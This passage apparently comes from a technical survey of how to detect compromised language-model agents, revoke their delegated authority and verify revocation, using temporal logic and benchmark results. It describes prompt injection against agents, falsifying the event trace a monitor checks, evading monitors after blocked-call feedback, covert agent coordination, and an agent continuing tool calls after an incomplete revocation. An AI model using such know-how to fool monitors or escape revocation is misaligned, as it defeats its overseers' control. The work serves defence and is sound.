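The operator U ("until") works like W, except that its right-hand side must eventually become true. The first formula is therefore equivalent to ¬refund W check.

The fourth formula does not express its English version, because it contains no term for reading untrusted content. It has the same form as the first formula and means only that no message goes out before the first confirmation. Two short runs show the difference:

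- The agent sends a message without having read anything untrusted. The English rule allows this, but the formula forbids it.
- The agent obtains a confirmation, then reads an untrusted web page, then sends a message. The English rule forbids this, but the formula allows it.

The second run is the dangerous one because a single early confirmation permits every later message, including one prompted by an attacker's text. If read_untrusted marks the step where the agent reads such text, G(read_untrusted → (¬send W confirm)) blocks sending after each such step until there is a new confirmation. A simple test would not reveal the mistake, because both formulas reject "read, send" and accept "read, confirm, send". Xiao and colleagues have a language model draft the formulas and people review them in translation, so the reviewers need to catch mistakes like this one.

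### What ContrAgent blocked and what it missed

The only live test used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields, each with written operating procedures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly refused from 32% to 98%, while the share of permitted tasks completed fell only from 91% to 90%. When the procedures were put in the agent's prompt instead, the system refused 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones. With a weaker model as the agent, the refusal rate fell to 45% using the prompt but stayed at 98% using ContrAgent. Enforcement by ContrAgent therefore doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, which is desirable in a defence against compromise.

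AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email. ContrAgent treats values in tool outputs as untrusted unless the user has also named them. It blocks actions with outside effects if their target is untrusted and does not belong to the task. This rule compares values, so the results do not depend only on the faulty formula.

Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 language models. The share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false alarms on 0.8% of harmless tasks. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, the results were:

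| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Added time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | none |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Trained classifier | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |

ContrAgent's advantages are speed and reproducible verdicts, but the tool filter stopped more attacks and completed as many tasks. A second version of ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate to 0.79%, but Xiao and colleagues derived its rules from the attacks they tested it on, so this figure doesn't predict performance on new attacks.

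Even the 11.1% may be optimistic. The rules used each task's legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed system would not have. A replay also ends at the first blocked call, whereas a live agent still under the attacker's influence might try something else. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others were complete once the agent had written its reply. The remaining 18% used tool calls with legitimate values.

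R-Judge tests detection after the fact, on 571 recorded conversations, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent's precision was 97.0% and its recall 87.0%, so it wrongly flagged about 8 safe conversations and missed about 39 unsafe ones. Its F1 score of 91.8% was above GPT-4o's 74.4% and slightly above the human baseline of about 89%, though a language-model judge with a memory of past cases did better. In the cases ContrAgent missed, the harm lay in the meaning of the text, not in the order or content of tool calls.

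None of these figures is a detection rate for comp(a), because breaking a rule is not the same as being compromised. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn in 97% to 99% of the runs where it achieved the right outcome. A system that revoked trust after any violation would have dropped the agent in nearly all of these successful runs. Without that rule, the agent still broke others, so a designer has to decide which violations count as evidence of a takeover. Trained detectors are a statistical alternative, but they also make errors.

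ContrAgent blocks actions but doesn't revoke trust. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent an explanation and, where possible, the next required step. This helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it also shows a compromised one which rule to evade. ContrAgent then removes the blocked call from the monitored trace, so a rule over that trace cannot count failed attempts. To connect blocking with revocation, a designer could keep a separate record blocked(a) and require, for example, that a third blocked call lead to a verdict det(M,a) and the revocation of trust within a fixed number of steps.

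### When the monitor is compromised

Both approaches depend on a trusted component. Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation module is correct. Xiao and colleagues trust the agent's software framework to report events faithfully and treat protecting the reporting channel as out of scope.

An attacker who controls the framework can falsify the trace that ContrAgent checks, much as a sensor attack falsifies the input to a spacecraft alarm. Inserting a policy check that never took place moves the automaton to "cleared", and deleting every third transfer from the trace keeps the count within its limit for longer. In both cases, the monitor correctly evaluates a false trace. One safeguard is to give the tools' credentials to the monitor instead of the agent, so that a call the monitor has not seen cannot succeed.

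A compromised validation module can keep VM(e) true for a compromised entity, which breaks the withdrawal rule but not HP9, or set VM(e) to false for healthy entities, which leaves the host without help. Adding a second module solves only one of these problems. If the host needs approval from both modules, one uncompromised module is enough to exclude a compromised entity, but one compromised module can exclude every healthy entity. If approval from either is enough, one uncompromised module can keep healthy entities available, but one compromised module can keep a compromised entity approved.

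With 2f + 1 modules, of which at most f are compromised, the host can avoid both problems by calling e only while at least f + 1 of them approve it. A healthy entity keeps the approval of the f + 1 honest modules. A compromised entity eventually has at most f approvals, provided *every* honest module detects the compromise or receives proof it can check. If f = 1 and only one of the two honest modules detects the compromise, the other honest module and the compromised one still approve the entity, and the host keeps calling it.

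The host may also be the compromised agent, since its core is a language model that reads text from users and external entities. If the communication layer enforces HP9 in ordinary code, an injected instruction cannot make the host call an unvalidated entity. But VM(e) does not depend on the content of the call, so the instruction can still make the host send a harmful order to a validated entity, such as a transfer to the attacker's account through the real transaction agent. The properties that Allegrini and colleagues offer against such attacks require the host to clarify each request or plan for it, but not to interpret it correctly. A monitor like ContrAgent can add limits on amounts and recipients.

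The bound f is no easier to justify for monitors than for other agents, since validation modules built on the same language model share its weaknesses. Deterministic monitors can't be persuaded, but several copies that read the same event stream will all miss any event missing from it.

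## Delegated authority: how a revocation reaches every agent that depends on it

When a host agent stops calling a compromised agent, it ends only its own calls. The compromised agent may already have handed part of the task to a second agent, which may have handed it to a third. Each handover is a delegation, in which one party lets another use some of its authority, such as the right to read a mailbox or make payments up to a limit. A series of delegations forms a delegation chain, which starts at a root, usually the person or firm that originally held the authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives. Both can be working correctly when an attacker takes over one of the agents.

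Agents usually prove their authority with a credential, such as an access token. A gateway, the program that guards a tool, checks the token before it lets a call through. Cancelling the compromised agent's token closes only one route to the tool. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe several others that may stay open:

- A sub-agent may hold its own token, derived from the first.
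- A gateway may have cached an earlier decision to accept the token.
- A queue may hold a job that no longer consults the token when it runs.
- A timer may start new work later.

A specification of revocation therefore has to settle which agents should lose their authority, and also when they can no longer use it.

### Which agents should lose their authority

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for choosing the agents. They represent delegations as arrows ("edges") in a graph G without cycles. An agent has authority as long as at least one path of valid edges leads to it from a root. If reach(G) is the set of agents with such a path, revoking an edge e should remove exactly

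T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

These are the agents that had a path from a root before the revocation and have none after it. Equivalently, they are the agents that could be reached from a root only through e.

Suppose the root delegates to A and to B, and both delegate to C. The paths are root→A→C and root→B→C.

| Revoked edges | Agents that keep authority | Agents that lose it |
|---|---|---|
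| root→A | B, C | A |
| root→B | A, C | B |
| root→A and root→B | none | A, B, C |

A program that computes each revocation from the original graph and combines the results would remove authority only from A and B, leaving C with authority that no longer traces back to the root. Processing the revocations in sequence avoids this mistake if the program updates the graph in between, because C depends on B alone once root→A is gone. But two firms that revoke at the same moment may each work from an outdated copy, so Liu and colleagues want the revocation command to accept a whole set of edges. When they sampled 39,991 sets of two to four edges in random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent for about 21% of the sets.

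If A is compromised, the operator must revoke *every* edge into A, because any remaining edge would keep A active. C then keeps its authority through B. That is right if C is healthy, but C may already have acted on A's instructions, and the rule does not determine whether C should keep its authority. The rule also applies only to agents that need just one source of authority. If C needed approval from both A and B, it should lose its authority when either is revoked.

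A gateway in another firm can check the result without asking a central server. The party that revokes sends three kinds of signed evidence:

1. For each agent that keeps its authority, a path of valid edges from a root.
2. For each agent that loses it, the complete list of edges into that agent. Every edge still valid on this list must start at another agent that loses its authority.
3. A roster of all agents, so that nobody can leave one out.

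This evidence is enough to prove that no removed agent still has a valid path. Such a path would have to enter the set of removed agents through a valid edge from a surviving agent, and the second kind of evidence rules out any such edge. The proof assumes that the firms running the agents do not sign conflicting evidence. It covers only the revocations that the gateway has seen, and Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of revocations out of scope.

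The main test of VERA ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 13 of the 25, some agent received authority from more than one other agent. The test then replayed 1,960 revocations of a single edge. Cancelling everything downstream of the edge gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and wrongly cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another source of authority. Cancelling only the agents visible to the revoking firm was right in 49.0% of cases, and missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another firm's domain. VERA was always right, but its rule also defines the right answer, so this result only checks that the program follows the rule. The workloads were controlled, so the other percentages don't estimate how often deployed systems fail. Shared agents seem to be common,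 since 31 of 47 graphs extracted from third-party LangGraph applications contained a node with several parents.

### Work that is already under way

An agent may leave jobs behind when it loses its authority. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a remote worker serves two roots, r_A and r_B. Work under r_A places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit. The cancellation, revocation and exit all took place, but the queue still holds the message, and the worker can still turn the reservation into a real effect. Shutting down the worker would prevent this effect but also stop the legitimate work for r_B.

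Zhu and Wang define a revocation as finished when the system reaches "root-scoped quiescence". In this state, the withdrawn authority of one root can no longer produce any new effect, though work under other roots may continue. Their protocol has four steps:

1. *Cut:* A ledger retires the root's current authority, after which nobody can issue or extend a delegation under it. Jobs that already have authority can still run.
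2. *Fence:* Every sink, the point at which a tool finally accepts an action, starts rejecting the retired authority.
3. *Account:* Every token, job, timer, reservation and message that depends on the retired authority gets a recorded end. It may have closed, expired, met a fence, taken effect before the fence went up, or moved to another root.
4. *Certify:* A verifier issues a certificate if the records are complete.

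The third step is needed because providers work asynchronously. A provider can report that it has nothing left to send, then accept new work and send a message. Before that message arrives, the recipient can report that it has received nothing. Both reports were true when made, but together they miss the job in transit. The protocol therefore gives every message a unique identity and matches each sending with exactly one recorded end.

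Each shared job carries a list of the sets of roots sufficient to authorize it. If the sets are {A} and {B}, either root is enough. A job running under A may then continue after A is retired, but only if it switches to B in a single step that repeats the authorization check. If the only set is {A, B}, the job needs both roots and loses its authority when A is retired. Switching from A to B does not change the job's remaining operation, so if a compromised agent wrote the job, a harmful operation could continue on B's authority unless the new check also considers where the job came from.

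The core of the guarantee fits into two formulas for every sink p and root r. Here fence(p,r) stays true once the fence is up, accept(p,r) means that p accepts an action under r's retired authority, and cert(r) means that the verifier has issued the certificate:

G(fence(p,r) → G ¬accept(p,r))

G(cert(r) → fence(p,r))

Together they imply G(cert(r) → G ¬accept(p,r)), so no sink accepts such an action after certification. The certificate does not undo earlier actions, and a payment that a sink accepted before its fence may still settle later.

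Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never issues a false certificate, under assumptions that include a complete list of sinks, working fences and exact accounting of messages. The complete list is probably the hardest assumption to meet, because the proof does not cover a tool that nobody registered. If a provider offers no way to inspect its jobs or block them, the verdict is "indeterminate". It stays indeterminate however long the verifier waits, since a provider with a leftover job could look the same from outside as one without.

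The tests cover 17 scenarios on a local ledger. The late effect went through in the two scenarios with only a cancellation and in the one with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the sink rejected the same effect, including after a restart and when a process worked from outdated data. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 traces and rejected 44 altered ones. These tests show that the program follows the protocol. No outside provider took part, so they don't show whether commercial services can supply the required fences and records.

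### Three meanings of "revoked"

Operators use "revoked" for at least three different conditions. In the formulas below, revoke(e) is true at the step when someone decides to withdraw delegation e, issued(e) is true once the issuer has sent the notice, and recv(r,e) is true once receiver r has stored it. The predicate effect(e) is true at any step when a tool commits an action under e. A later grant to the same agent counts as a new delegation.

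| Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|
| Notice issued | G(revoke(e) → F issued(e)) |
| Notice received | G(revoke(e) → F recv(r,e)), for every receiver r |
| No further effects | G(revoke(e) → F G ¬effect(e)) |

Only the third formula rules out continuing harm. The second can hold without it, because a receiver may store a notice that never reaches the gateways. The third can also hold without the second, because a credential can expire without any notice.

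With F≤d in place of F, a finite log can refute the third formula, but it can never confirm that no further effect will come. Zhu and Wang deal with the future by assuming that fences hold. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, instead restrict the claim to a stated list of gateways and calls and a fixed period of observation. (Liu and Yu also worked on VERA.)

They divide a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it (C0), queues a notice (C1) and receives an acknowledgement (C2), and the receiver stores the notice (C3). Every gateway then installs the block (C4), and no forbidden effect occurs during the observation period (C5). Evidence from C0 to C3 can't establish completion, because every gateway may install the block in one run, while in another run with identical records up to C3, one gateway never receives it and lets a call through. Two such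 runs can form a critical pair, as in spacecraft diagnosis.

Liu and colleagues reproduced the second run on 16 cloud machines with Keycloak, an open-source identity server. Two receivers each passed notices on to four gateways, and a firewall rule blocked only the link from receiver B to its gateways. B acknowledged and stored each notice, so the issuer's records showed a successful delivery. Of 225 calls made after the revocation, all 112 that went through B's gateways took effect. The result was the same in each of 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. When the link worked, no call took effect. The 49.78% failure rate reflects how Liu and colleagues assigned calls to gateways, so it does not estimate how often such failures happen.

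They also revoked authority while a language-model agent was working on tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark for tool use. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the revocation notice stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. This shows that a live agent can exploit the gap, but because the agent succeeded in only 4 of the 60 task runs, it doesn't show how much damage a capable one would do.

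A second delivery route does not necessarily help. Keycloak also lets receivers fetch notices, which worked in a separate test. But once a receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, Keycloak no longer lists it as pending, so the receiver cannot fetch it. Liu and colleagues conclude that repair needs either a trigger tied to missing confirmations from the gateways, an independently readable source of events, or a notice that stays pending until the gateways have installed the block.

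Their monitor reports completion only when every gateway has confirmed the block, the observation period has ended, and every listed call has a recorded denial and no effect. A late confirmation doesn't erase an earlier violation. In eight test cases, treating C3 as completion produced seven false reports of success and treating C4 as completion produced five, while the full rule produced none. These cases came from the monitor's own test set, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure it independently.

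### Push notices and credentials that lapse

A system can end authority by sending a notice or by ceasing to renew a credential. These methods leave the system exposed for different lengths of time after the decision to revoke. Since that decision comes only after somebody has detected the compromise, the detection delay adds to the total exposure in both cases.

If every gateway enforces a pushed revocation notice within δ seconds of the decision to revoke, the revoked authority lasts at most δ seconds. An agent that makes v calls per second can make at most v·δ calls in that time.

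The issuer of a *heartbeat credential* renews it at regular intervals, and each renewal is valid for L seconds. In the worst case, the issuer signs a renewal just before deciding to revoke, and the credential lapses L seconds later on the issuer's clock. Even if no message arrives, a gateway whose clock is up to ε seconds behind accepts the credential for at most L + ε seconds, or v·(L + ε) calls.

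*AITH* (Chen, 2026) presents a protocol that people can use to delegate authority to AI agents. The protocol uses push notices, and *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports that it revokes authority within one second. Tallam also reports that Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, has checked all five of the protocol's security theorems against a Dolev–Yao intruder. Such an intruder can block every message, so no theorem in that model can guarantee that a notice arrives within a second, and the one-second figure can apply only while the network works. Tallam's other figures (79.5% autonomous execution, 6.1% escalation to a person and 14.4% blocked) describe the protocol's ordinary operation, not revocation.

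Saurabh Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026) applies the second approach to swarms of AI agents. According to Liu and colleagues, its evaluation covers heartbeat expiry, how revocations spread by gossip between agents, and the tool calls that swarms of language-model agents make after a revocation. *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents that use MCP and A2A, uses a simpler version of this approach. Its first release has no revocation and relies on tokens that last less than an hour.

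Delegation chains can lengthen the heartbeat bound. Suppose each agent renews the credential of the next one, and the gateway checks only the credential of the agent that calls. When the root stops renewing A's credential, it lapses within L seconds. But A may renew the credential of the next agent, C, just before then, so C's credential can last up to 2L seconds after the root stops, and that of an agent k steps from the root can last up to k·L. A compromised A could extend C's access further by signing renewals in advance. If the gateway requires every credential in the chain to be current, the bound returns to L plus the clock error for every agent.

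A third option is to limit use. Tallam describes a proof by Parakhin that an agent that must recheck its authority after every n operations can carry out at most n unauthorized ones, however fast it works. With a time limit, the number of unauthorized operations grows with the agent's speed. However, a slow agent could take months to use up its n operations, so it makes sense to set both limits.

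### What a network partition does

Suppose a network partition stops the issuer and a gateway from exchanging messages for P seconds, starting at the decision to revoke, while the compromised agent can still reach the gateway. A push notice can't arrive until the partition ends, so the exposure grows to P + δ seconds, or continues indefinitely if the partition never ends. The heartbeat bound stays at L + ε seconds.

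For the following figures, we assume that an agent makes ten calls per second and that the notice delay and clock error are each one second.

| Mechanism | Most calls after the decision, network working | Most calls with a ten-minute partition |
|---|---|---|
| Push notice | 10 | 6,010 |
| Heartbeat credential, L = 60 seconds | 610 | 610 |
| Both together | 10 | 610 |
| One-hour token without revocation | 36,010 | 36,010 |
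| Limit of 100 calls between checks | 100 | 100 |

Heartbeats maintain the exposure bound during a partition by letting unrenewed credentials lapse, including those of healthy agents. If the issuer renews credentials every h seconds, a credential may have only L − h seconds left when the partition begins. With L = 60 and h = 20, that is 40 seconds. For healthy agents to keep working through a partition of P seconds, L must be at least P + h, which makes the exposure bound longer than P.

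Every protocol faces this tradeoff, because a gateway cut off by the partition can't tell whether the issuer has revoked a credential. If the gateway would keep serving a healthy agent for P seconds, it will also serve a revoked one for P seconds. The designer has to decide which actions to allow during a partition, and might let agents read documents but not make payments.

Liu and colleagues compared push notices, repair and polling in a simulation of 1,000 gateways. With 20% of the notices suppressed, push notices combined with an independent repair route let through an average of 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for regular polling of a log. With 50% suppressed, the combination let through only 1.7, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, compared with 6.0 for polling and a limit of 8.1 set in advance. These figures don't apply to a gateway that is completely cut off,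 because the repair route has to stay reachable.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that create new versions of themselves. If an operator revokes an agent while one of its descendants is offline, the descendant may later present a cached grant that still looks valid. In their protocol, the gateway checks every action against a current record of the agent's whole line of descent. If the gateway can't get a current record, it denies the action or holds it back. Restoring an old version of an agent creates a new member of the line and does not bring back the old grant, so repairing an agent and readmitting it remain separate decisions.

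Zhu and Wang prove that revocation reaches all descendants if every protected action passes through the gateway and the record is complete. Their prototype reproduced all 32 expected decisions in each of two local set-ups. It does not verify signatures or authenticate callers, so those parts of the design remain untested assumptions.

### A compromised agent upstream of a valid credential

An upstream agent can be compromised while every credential below it is still valid. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) studies a chain U → A → B → C → T, in which user U delegates to agent A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, which calls a protected tool T. After the delegations, a monitor reports that A is compromised. Nobody has revoked B's or C's credentials, and both agents may be working normally. A gateway that checks only C's identity, permissions and request lets the call through, even if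 the request originated with the attacker.

Revoking the edge from U to A would remove all three agents, if they have no other source of authority. Khan and Syed propose a more gradual response. They distinguish D_C, the most that C may ever do under its delegation, from E_C(t), what it may do at time t, and require

E_C(t) ⊆ D_C

If D_C allows C to read an account and make payments, E_C(t) might shrink to reading alone after the report about A. The constraint doesn't force this, because it also holds if E_C(t) always equals D_C and nobody ever responds to the report. The protection comes from the policy, which determines how a report about one agent affects the others. For the payment example, a suitable requirement would be

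G(det(M,A) → F≤d G ¬pay(C,A))

where pay(C,A) means that C makes a payment on a task that came through A. This strengthens the gate in the general requirement, since permission to rely on C now depends on the agents above it as well.

The policy can also confine C to a "jail" mode with fewer permissions. Reports can travel up the chain too. If C reads a malicious document, the system reassesses the parts of A's and B's work that depend on C, but does not treat A and B as compromised.

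In their Agent-ZTA proposal, Khan and Syed state five security properties and work through examples, but leave evaluation to later work. They assume that something else detects the compromise, that the records of delegation are reliable, and that every protected call passes through the gateway. When a required report about an agent's condition is missing or out of date, Agent-ZTA denies the request by default. This is safe during a partition, but an attacker who can block the reports can stop healthy agents from working.

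Khan and Syed evaluate each request along the path by which C received the task, so a problem at A need not affect C's work for others. This separation is harder to maintain if C is a language model than if it is an ordinary program. If C keeps one memory for all its tasks, an instruction from A may influence a payment that C later makes for B on the path root→B→C. Every edge on that path is valid and no agent on it is under suspicion, so a check of the path would allow the payment.

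## Trained detectors of compromised agents: what their error rates do to the guarantee

Every scheme for revoking delegated authority begins with a report that some agent is compromised. Among language-model agents, that report usually comes from a classifier, a program trained or tuned on examples to separate compromised behaviour from normal behaviour. A rule-based monitor can establish that an agent broke a rule, but a classifier only estimates whether an agent is compromised, so det(i,a) can be true when comp(a) is false, or false when comp(a) is true. The classifier's hit rate, or recall, is the share of compromised cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases it flags.

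Such a classifier does not satisfy the general requirement's completeness and accuracy conditions, because it can miss the same compromised agent at every check in one run and flag a healthy agent in another. The requirement must therefore set a maximum probability for such runs.

### Adding a probability to the requirement

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "on all paths" with a bound on probability. Its simplest models are discrete-time Markov chains, which *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) defines as finite sets of states in which the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities along it. P≥p[φ] is true at a state if the paths that start there satisfy φ with probability at least p. Completeness with a deadline becomes

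AG(comp(a) → P≥p[F≤d det(M,a)])

From every reachable state in which agent a is compromised, monitor M must flag a within d steps with probability at least p. For an agent b that stays healthy, a separate bound, P≥q[G≤n ¬det(M,b)], requires that, with probability at least q, M does not flag b within n steps.

Checking these formulas requires converting the classifier's error rates into transition probabilities. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) does this for a car that must stop if a pedestrian is on the sidewalk. It starts from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each kind of object. The car classifies the object again at every step and acts on the label, so the probability of each move is the sum of the matrix entries for the labels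 that lead to it. Multiplying these probabilities along a path treats each classification as independent of the previous ones, even though the car is looking at the same object throughout.

This work has barely begun for language-model agents. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs and computes the probability of G ¬unsafe from the current state. Among the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, it is the only one that treats safety probabilistically.

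### One compromised agent among a hundred

Suppose a system has 100 agents, one of them compromised. From the step after the takeover, M checks every agent once per step, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Assume for now that all checks are independent.

M misses the compromised agent three times in a row with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so it detects the agent within three checks with probability 0.999. The system satisfies the completeness formula with p = 0.999 and d = 3.

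The flags are much less reliable. One round of checks produces on average 0.9 correct flags and 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 false ones, so only about 48% of the expected flags are correct. The percentage is this low because compromise is rare. If 50 of the 100 agents were compromised, about 99% of the same classifier's expected flags would be correct.

If a single flag revokes trust for good, false alarms also accumulate:

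| Checks so far | Compromised agent flagged | A given healthy agent never flagged | Healthy agents flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.970 | 2.9 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.904 | 9.5 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.366 | 62.8 |

A healthy agent passes 100 checks without being flagged with probability of only about 0.37. With no deadline, M eventually flags the compromised agent with probability 1, because the probability that M misses it on every check is zero. By the same argument, M eventually flags every healthy agent with probability 1. The n in the accuracy bound should therefore cover an agent's whole working life.

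One remedy is to set the threshold for whole runs instead of single checks. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for a related problem, stopping agents that are heading for a wrong answer. It collects runs that ended well, records the highest suspicion score in each, and sets the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it. With a chosen confidence, the probability of *any* false alarm during a good run is then at most α, regardless of how long the run is or how strongly its scores depend on one another. For 95% confidence, the procedure needs at least 59 good runs if α is 5%, and 299 if α is 1%. With fewer, it sets the threshold to infinity and the alarm never sounds. The bound assumes that future good runs resemble the calibration runs. It also covers each run separately, so an agent that works through many runs faces the same risk in each.

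### AcMAS: reading an agent's activations

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, present AcMAS, a detector that ignores what agents write. As a language model generates text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. AcMAS takes the final layer's activations h at the end of each response and compares their direction with a prototype μ, an average from runs without an attack:

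δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

It flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, normally 0.12, which Xu and colleagues chose using labelled examples. The computation takes a few milliseconds.

The tests covered three kinds of attack: plausible but misleading text in an agent's input, manipulated tool outputs, and false information in an agent's memory. Up to 40% of the agents were compromised. Across five datasets, AcMAS had a hit rate of 92–95% and a false-alarm rate of 4–7%. G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that analyses the graph of messages between agents, had a hit rate of 78–82% and a false-alarm rate of 20–26% when agents worked in synchronised rounds. It performed much worse without synchronised rounds.

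The reported precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 95%, but it would be much lower in the system of 100 agents. With a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, only about 16% of the expected flags there would be correct. The published figures agree only if about half of the judged responses came from compromised agents, which is hard to reconcile with the stated maximum of 40%.

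It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the attack itself. In the paper's memory-poisoning example, healthy agents are told to answer the query, while attackers are told to answer from the supplied texts and convince the others. This difference in instructions could shift the activations even if every supplied text were true. A healthy agent told to argue from documents would be a useful control.

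AcMAS also depends on building the prototype from tasks similar to those the agents perform. With a prototype built from common-sense questions, it flagged every healthy agent on a set of tool-use tasks. Adding 300 attack-free runs of the tool-use tasks to the original 100 runs reduced the false-alarm rate to 7%. Xu and colleagues say that replacing the old prototype with a new one takes only 50 to 100 runs.

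The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the detector, and Xu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. This is a serious gap, since in *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) a different filter on models' internal states rejected none of 65 malicious states once the attacker optimised against it. AcMAS also needs access to the model's activations, so an operator can't use it on a commercial model that runs behind an online service.

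### Sentinel Agents: listening to the conversation

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a detector that needs only the agents' messages. A sentinel reads everything that agents post to a shared conversation and reports to a coordinator, which can quarantine an agent or revoke its access. The prototype combines four text patterns, a check for suspicious sequences of messages, and a language model that scores each message for five kinds of risk. It monitors messages without intercepting them, so a harmful message reaches the other agents before the sentinel has assessed it.

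The main test used 1,000 messages that another language model had written, half of them attacks. With Gemma 4 12B as the inspecting model, the results were:

| Type of message | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 100 of 100 |
| Tool abuse | 47 of 50 |
| Identity attack | 44 of 50 |
| Prompt injection | 160 of 200 |
| Hallucination | 68 of 100 |
| All attacks | 419 of 500 (83.8%) |
| Benign | 57 of 500 (11.4%) |

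The sentinel flagged all 180 easy attacks but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. Many benign messages were deliberately difficult, such as quotations of attacks, so the false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary traffic. The messages were fixed in advance, so again the attacker could not adapt. Gosmar and Dahl did not test agents that collude.

These figures are per message, not per agent. An honest agent that invents a fact counts as an attacker in the test, although comp(a) is false. The test also doesn't measure quarantine. If the coordinator quarantined an agent at the first flag, and false alarms were independent, a healthy agent that sent 20 messages like the benign ones in the test would have only about a 9% chance of avoiding quarantine.

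The threshold matters almost as much as the model. At the same thresholds, Qwen3 8B flagged only 43% of attacks and 2% of benign messages. After Gosmar and Dahl tuned its threshold on half of the data, the share of attacks it caught in the other half rose from 40% to 69%, while false alarms rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Gemma took over nine seconds to inspect each message on a laptop, which adds to the detection delay.

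### When the same attack escapes every check

The 0.999 in the example is correct only if the classifier's misses are independent across checks. Suppose instead that the classifier never detects 10% of attacks and always detects the rest. Its hit rate on a single check is still 90%, but further checks don't raise it. In an intermediate case, the classifier never detects 5% of attacks and detects the others about 95% of the time on each check.

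| Checks | Independent misses | 5% of attacks never recognised | 10% of attacks never recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.900 |

All three classifiers score 90% on a benchmark that tests each attack once. A tester has to check the same attack repeatedly to tell them apart.

Gosmar and Dahl ran Gemma twice on all 1,000 messages. Every risk score was identical, so the second run missed the same 81 attacks as the first. If the misses had been independent, both runs would have missed only about 13 attacks. The identical scores are not surprising, because they had chosen settings that remove most of the randomness, but they mean that repeating the check gains nothing. Adding a second detector may not help either. The text patterns alone caught 26% of attacks but none of the 81 that Gemma missed, when about 21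 would be expected if the two detectors' misses were independent.

Waiting can help if an attack leaves new evidence as it proceeds. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) study an attack that hides encrypted fragments of a malicious program in several tools. An external step assembles the fragments after the run. Their detector, which reads the run so far, flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps remaining. It raised false alarms on about 1% of the runs without fragments, and on a larger share of those in which fragments appeared but were never assembled. The deadline is an event, the assembly of the fragments, so the requirement is P≥p[¬assemble W det], which means that with probability at least p, the fragments are not assembled before the run is flagged (det). The 99.5% applies to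 this kind of attack and is weak evidence about how well the detector would catch one that leaves different traces.

Some attacks may leave no usable evidence. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that agents can coordinate through messages that are indistinguishable from harmless ones, even to an observer who reads every message. A run with such coordination and a harmless run form a critical pair, as in spacecraft diagnosis, and no amount of training would enable a detector to tell them apart.

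### What a benchmark samples and what a formula covers

A Markov chain can represent attacks that the classifier never recognises. The modeller adds a variable, fixed at the moment of takeover, that records whether the attack is recognisable. If 10% of attacks are unrecognisable, the probability of detection averaged over all attacks is 0.9. The completeness formula still fails for every p above zero, because AG applies the bound to each compromised state separately, and the probability of detection is zero from some of those states.

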